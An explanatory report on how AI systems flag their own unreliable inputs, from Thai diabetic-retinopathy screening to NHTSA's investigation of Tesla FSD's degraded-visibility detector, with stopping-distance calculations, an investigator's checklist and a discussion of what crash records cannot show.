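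The model was right to give no result when it couldn't make out the retina, but the follow-up was weak. Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Nurses wasted time retaking photographs, and some nurses believed the rejected images showed no disease.

Google kept the check that rejected poor images but began sending those images to people who might be able to read them. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began reviewing the rejected images alongside the patients' records, so that only patients who needed a referral had to travel.

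*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later reported results from a larger study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while specialists who re-read every image as a safeguard caught 84.8%. Clinics referred 31.5% of patients because of disease, poor eyesight or unusable images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) puts the share of rejected images in that study between 8% and 39%, so unusable images remained a serious problem in some settings.

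Google has since expanded the programme. HIT Consultant reports a plan for 6 million free screenings over ten years and for use in Thai public hospitals. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) describes a deployment elsewhere in which 93.6% of screenings succeeded, far more than in the early Thai clinics, although the equipment and patients may have differed.

Thresholds vary widely between products. Retinal Physician describes a comparison in England of eight approved systems, which wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of screenings with no visible disease. If every flagged case went to a human grader, the best system would cut the graders' work by 77% and the worst by 26%.

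### How much time a handover has

A patient can wait for a specialist, but a car keeps moving while its driver works out what is wrong. The stopping-distance formula turns that delay into metres. Assume that a driver needs 1.5 seconds to start braking and that the car then slows by 7 metres per second squared. At 31 metres per second (112 km/h), it travels

31 × 1.5 + 31² / (2 × 7) = 46.5 + 68.6 = 115 metres

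If fog limits visibility to 60 metres, the highest speed from which the driver can stop in time is the solution of

1.5v + v²/14 = 60

which is about 20 metres per second, or 73 km/h. The 1.5 seconds is a generous assumption for someone who has stopped watching the road, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Time until braking starts | Distance to stop from 31 m/s | Highest safe speed with 60 m of visibility |
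|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 84 m | 92 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 115 m | 73 km/h |
| 4 s | 193 m | 44 km/h |
| 10 s | 379 m | 21 km/h |

If the monitor waits one second to confirm an alarm, it screens out brief false ones, but the vehicle travels 31 metres in that time at motorway speed. Added to the driver's 1.5 seconds, this delay lowers the safe speed in the fog from 73 to 59 km/h. On a wet road, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, the safe speed is 60 km/h even without the confirmation delay.

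A car that hands over to the driver before braking uses up most of the distance available for braking. Suppose it enters fog at 31 metres per second with a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead. A driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds hits the lorry at 28 metres per second. Automatic braking after half a second cuts the impact speed to 18 metres per second, which is still a severe crash. To avoid the lorry, the car has to begin slowing while it can still see at least 84 metres ahead, so the monitor needs to respond to shrinking visibility well before the camera becomes useless.

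It is safer for the car to slow down as soon as the monitor raises an alarm, ask the driver to take over while it is slowing, and continue to a stop if nobody responds. Because the car is already braking, the driver's reaction time doesn't add to the stopping distance. In a false alarm, the car loses some speed, which it can regain once the alarm clears. Slowing gently from 31 to 20 metres per second, at 3 metres per second squared, takes less than four seconds and about 94 metres, which gives the traffic behind time to react.

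## Judging a deployed system from crash records

A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, centers on how early the car detects poor visibility and warns its driver. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has published its side of the correspondence. Outsiders can use these documents to judge the deployed system, but only to a limited extent, because the documents are about crashes and most drives through fog or glare end without one.

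### Radar removed, a detector added

Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would build new cars without radar, and soon began disabling the radar in cars already on the road, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. For the camera-only design, Tesla developed a degradation detection system, which is supposed to alert the driver when the cameras' view is impaired. Tesla sent the system to new and existing cars as a software update.

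On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged hit and killed a pedestrian. Fortune (2024) identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y and the place as Rimrock, Arizona. A federal order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if a driver-assistance system was active in the 30 seconds before impact. Tesla reported this crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detector the next day.

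NHTSA opened the investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). It cited four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and covered about 2.4 million cars. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million. Bloomberg News notes that this stage could provide the basis for a recall. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

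Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the data on each crash (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026) lists no recall or closure since the March upgrade.

The public may never read the answers. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version.

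### What NHTSA found in nine crashes

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) ended the first stage, and a companion document with the same title opened the second. By then the count had risen to nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, alerted the driver only immediately before the crash, or both. In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

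In those additional crashes, therefore, the perception software missed a vehicle and the monitor did not warn the driver in time that a miss was likely. Both failures may have had the same cause, because the car's only view of the road ahead comes from the cameras that the monitor is checking. NHTSA has not published enough detail to show whether they did.

NHTSA also changed its description of the problem. In 2024 it was a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility, and by 2026 it was a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. The newer wording suits a Level 2 system, where the driver is expected to take over when the system can't cope. But a car could avoid this failure by alerting the driver in good time and still drive into fog at full speed. A driverless car can't rely on an alert. According to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi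 plan* (2025), NHTSA separately asked Tesla how its planned driverless taxis would react to reduced visibility.

According to Tesla's own analysis, the updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. It would not necessarily have prevented them, because the driver would still have had to respond. With only nine crashes, the result is compatible with the update helping in anywhere from 7% to 70% of such crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, and it was concerned about the detector both before and after the change.

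An earlier Tesla recall is a reason for caution about software fixes. In December 2023, the company recalled about 2 million cars to add safeguards against misuse of Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. Digital Trends points out that a high recall completion rate shows that cars received an update but doesn't show whether it worked. Four months after the recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix because cars that already had it had crashed.

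The true number of crashes in poor visibility may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Owners' complaints did not reveal more crashes, as NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists none. NHTSA plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data it gave NHTSA on 22 reported incidents, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight, but the details are confidential.

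### A checklist from the July 2026 letter

Most of NHTSA's 24 requests would apply to any system that depends on a person to take over. The table groups those most relevant to degraded sensing.

| Ask the manufacturer for | Use |
|---|---|
| Time from when an obstruction comes into view to when the system recognises it | Finding out whether the monitor is fast enough |
| Time from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement | Working out how long the driver has |
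| Any braking or steering at or before disengagement | Distinguishing a car that slows down from one that only warns |
| Conditions in which the system stays engaged, conditions in which it disengages, and conditions it cannot recognise | Locating likely silent failures |
| Greatest detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Setting a safe speed for each condition |
| Each alert's trigger, appearance and sound, and whether the driver can dismiss it | Judging whether a distracted driver would notice |
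| Every change to the alerts, with the studies behind it | Checking whether the change made drivers respond better or worse |
| The monitor's threshold, with its correct alarms, false alarms and misses | Calculating error rates |
| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data | Checking whether those error rates apply to these conditions |
| Changes that reduced needless braking, and their effect on missed detections | Finding out what the smoother ride cost |
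| For each crash, the software version, the alerts given and the time since the last one | Separating missing alerts from late ones |

The time intervals need to be kept separate because a short one can hide a long one. A monitor that issues an alert within half a second of detecting fog seems quick, even if it took 2 seconds to detect the fog, during which the car travelled 62 metres at motorway speed. A tester should also ask for the slowest cases in each condition, not only the average.

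The hardest item for a manufacturer to answer is which conditions its system can't recognise, because it can list only those it has discovered. The detection distances provide a partial check. If the cameras' range falls sharply in smoke but smoke isn't listed as a condition that triggers an alert, the manufacturer has found a silent failure. NHTSA asks for physical measurements such as visibility range or fog density with these figures, so an outsider can repeat the test. Its definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions that the car can't clear for itself, and it excludes general rain and darkness, for example, because wipers and headlights may deal with them. Anyone reusing the list should add heavy rain and dirty lenses.

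In a separate request, NHTSA asks about a 2024 update in which Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Removing the chime could be justified, because drivers learn to ignore a chime that is usually a false alarm, but a driver who is looking elsewhere will not see a silent alert on a screen. Records of how many drivers took over after each version of the alert, and how quickly, would show which effect was larger.

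In the letter, NHTSA treats false alarms as part of the same problem. It asks about every update since April 2023 that reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether the monitor's missed detections then increased. Raising the alarm threshold usually makes a car more comfortable but its monitor less sensitive, so an investigator who looked only at missed detections would not learn why a manufacturer had accepted them.

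NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) asked how each alert manages the confidence that the system conveys in its ability to drive. Drivers also form expectations before they get into the car. In 2026, NHTSA listed 15 public statements, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each matched the system's design and test performance. A driver who believes that claim has less reason to take over when fog thickens.

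### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

Tesla argues that a second type of sensor can add more error than it removes. Teslarati quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, saying that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention", in which they disagree with the cameras and the software has to determine which is right. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes an earlier post in which Musk wrote that cameras had become so good that radar was lowering the signal-to-noise ratio. He added that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough.

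Conflict between sensors is a problem, as it was with two angle-of-attack vanes. Ordinary car radar also has trouble distinguishing a stopped vehicle from a bridge or a road sign.

However, a monitor can act on a conflict between sensors without resolving it. If radar detects a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera image shows only haze, the car can slow down and alert the driver. Many false echoes would make this tiresome, but gentle slowing is far less harmful than a collision. A radar echo might have helped in the additional crashes that NHTSA found, in which FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead.

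Fog and strong sunlight can impair lidar as well as cameras, though not always at the same time. Jalopnik's argument that glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar or lidar is therefore fair for radar but overstated for lidar. Camera-only cars now compete directly with cars that also use lidar and radar. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes Tesla's planned Cybercab, which has eight cameras and no lidar or radar, and Waymo's cars, which use their sensors to build a detailed 3D model of their surroundings.

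Musk's position is less absolute than his slogans. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. The site's editor, a persistent critic of Tesla, replied that such radar did exist. If both men are right about the value of a good radar, they still disagree about whether the available ones are good enough, and it remains in dispute whether software can merge radar and camera data without creating new errors.

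Tesla also told investors in April 2025 that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminated the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, the test results, and a list of the cars that can use it. If the method feeds raw sensor readings to the neural network, as its name suggests, it could preserve detail that ordinary image processing throws away. It could not recover detail from a saturated pixel, and it would do little about fog or dust, which scatter or block the light before it reaches the lens.

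There is little public evidence on the effects of Tesla's decision to remove radar. InsideEVs relays a Washington Post report, based on interviews with nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, officials and other experts, that crashes and near misses increased after Tesla disabled radar. Some engineers had tried to talk Musk out of the decision. These accounts deserve weight because some came from insiders, but they do not provide a crash rate. NHTSA has requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek infers from the title that the document shows radar detects hazards that cameras miss, but its contents are not public.

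Tesla probably has better evidence. It disabled radar in cars already on the road, so the same cars drove first with radar and then without it. Comparing their crashes and emergency braking in fog before and after the change would be close to an experiment, if analysts accounted for other software updates made around the same time. NHTSA has asked for any reduced-visibility tests from before or after the switch to cameras alone.

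### What crash records cannot show

The nine crashes are good evidence that the monitor can fail in ordinary glare, fog or dust, and that a driver may then get no useful warning. They don't show how often it fails, because when a warning works, there is usually no crash to record.

Suppose that cars enter fog 100,000 times, and 99,000 times the monitor gives a timely alert and the drivers avoid a crash. If nine of the other 1,000 occasions end in a crash, all nine records will show a late or missing alert, although the monitor worked 99% of the time. If the monitor worked only 1% of the time, every crash record would still show a late or missing alert. There would be about 890 crashes instead of nine, but an investigator can't interpret either number without knowing how often cars entered fog.

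In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators complain that NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel. The letter says NHTSA treats the federal crash reports as an early warning of possible defects, not as a basis for comparing companies. That purpose is reasonable, and the reports did prompt this investigation, but nobody can calculate from them whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver.

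Tesla's published safety figures do include mileage. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Tesla prefers to compare FSD with its estimate of 699,000 miles for the average US car, but the senators object that this average includes older cars and less severe crashes. The comparison with manually driven Teslas is fairer, but it still combines all weather conditions. The invented figures below show how a large overall advantage could hide a problem in poor visibility.

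| Conditions | Miles driven in each mode | Crashes with FSD | Crashes with manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99 million | 16 | 48 |
| Fog or glare | 1 million | 4 | 2 |
| All | 100 million | 20 | 50 |

In a hypothetical example, FSD has one crash per 5 million miles overall and manual driving has one per 2 million, close to the published figures. In fog or glare, however, FSD crashes twice as often as manual driving. Real comparisons are also biased if drivers switch FSD off when visibility gets bad, because the most difficult miles then count as manual driving.

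Some crashes never enter the data. Tesla's automatic reporting can miss a crash if the car has no mobile connection or the impact destroys its communication equipment, so severe crashes are more likely to be missing. The federal order does not cover near misses. NHTSA (2025) opened a separate audit of Tesla's delayed crash reports to check whether any were still outstanding or incomplete.

The definition of a relevant crash also affects the count. In its public statistics, Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the software was active within five seconds of impact. NHTSA used 30 seconds in its 2024 letter and 15 in 2026. If a driver takes control from FSD ten seconds before impact, the crash counts under both of NHTSA's definitions but not under Tesla's.

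In 2024, NHTSA's definition mentioned poor visibility that the car had detected or that a consumer had alleged. The 2026 letter added poor visibility identified in an assessment after the crash. This less obvious change matters more for silent failures because a car that fails to detect fog may leave no record of it, so a search of its logs for visibility warnings would miss the crashes that investigators most need to find.

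The public may learn little even from a reported crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes that involved Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so an outsider can't tell whether a sensor fault, a deliberate fallback or something else stopped the cars.

### Data that would give a rate

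The figure that an evaluator needs is

crash rate in poor visibility = crashes in poor visibility with FSD engaged / miles in poor visibility with FSD engaged

Calculating FSD's crash rate in poor visibility requires the number of crashes and the miles driven in those conditions. NHTSA has a partial crash count, and it has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model since July 2024, but not by visibility. Nine crashes would mean one per 1.1 million miles if FSD had driven 10 million miles in poor visibility, but the rate would be ten times as high if it had driven 1 million. Chance adds more uncertainty, since a system that averages anywhere from about 4 to 17 crashes over the same distance could plausibly have had nine.

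The car's own monitor can't supply the visibility data, because it would leave out the fog it failed to detect. Analysts could instead match each trip's time and location with weather records, and calculate sun glare from the time, location and direction of travel. Local dust is harder to measure, but people could label a random sample of video. Analysts would have to apply the same methods to manual driving in similar cars on similar roads, and count crashes in the same way.

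To judge the monitor itself, analysts would also need to know how many alerts it gave in good and bad visibility, and what each driver did next. Records of emergency braking and sudden swerves would help identify near misses, which are far more common than crashes. The senators want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, road type, operating conditions and some incidents that don't end in a crash, such as sudden stops.

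Large fleets already drive enough miles to test for a low crash rate in poor visibility. Suppose a regulator wanted 95% confidence that FSD crashes less than once per 500,000 miles in those conditions. By the rule of three, that would take about 1.5 million such miles without a crash, or 150 million miles in total if 1% of driving is in poor visibility. In a post that NHTSA quotes in its letter, Tesla said its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million a day. If FSD drove a tenth of those, it would reach 150 million miles in about a week.
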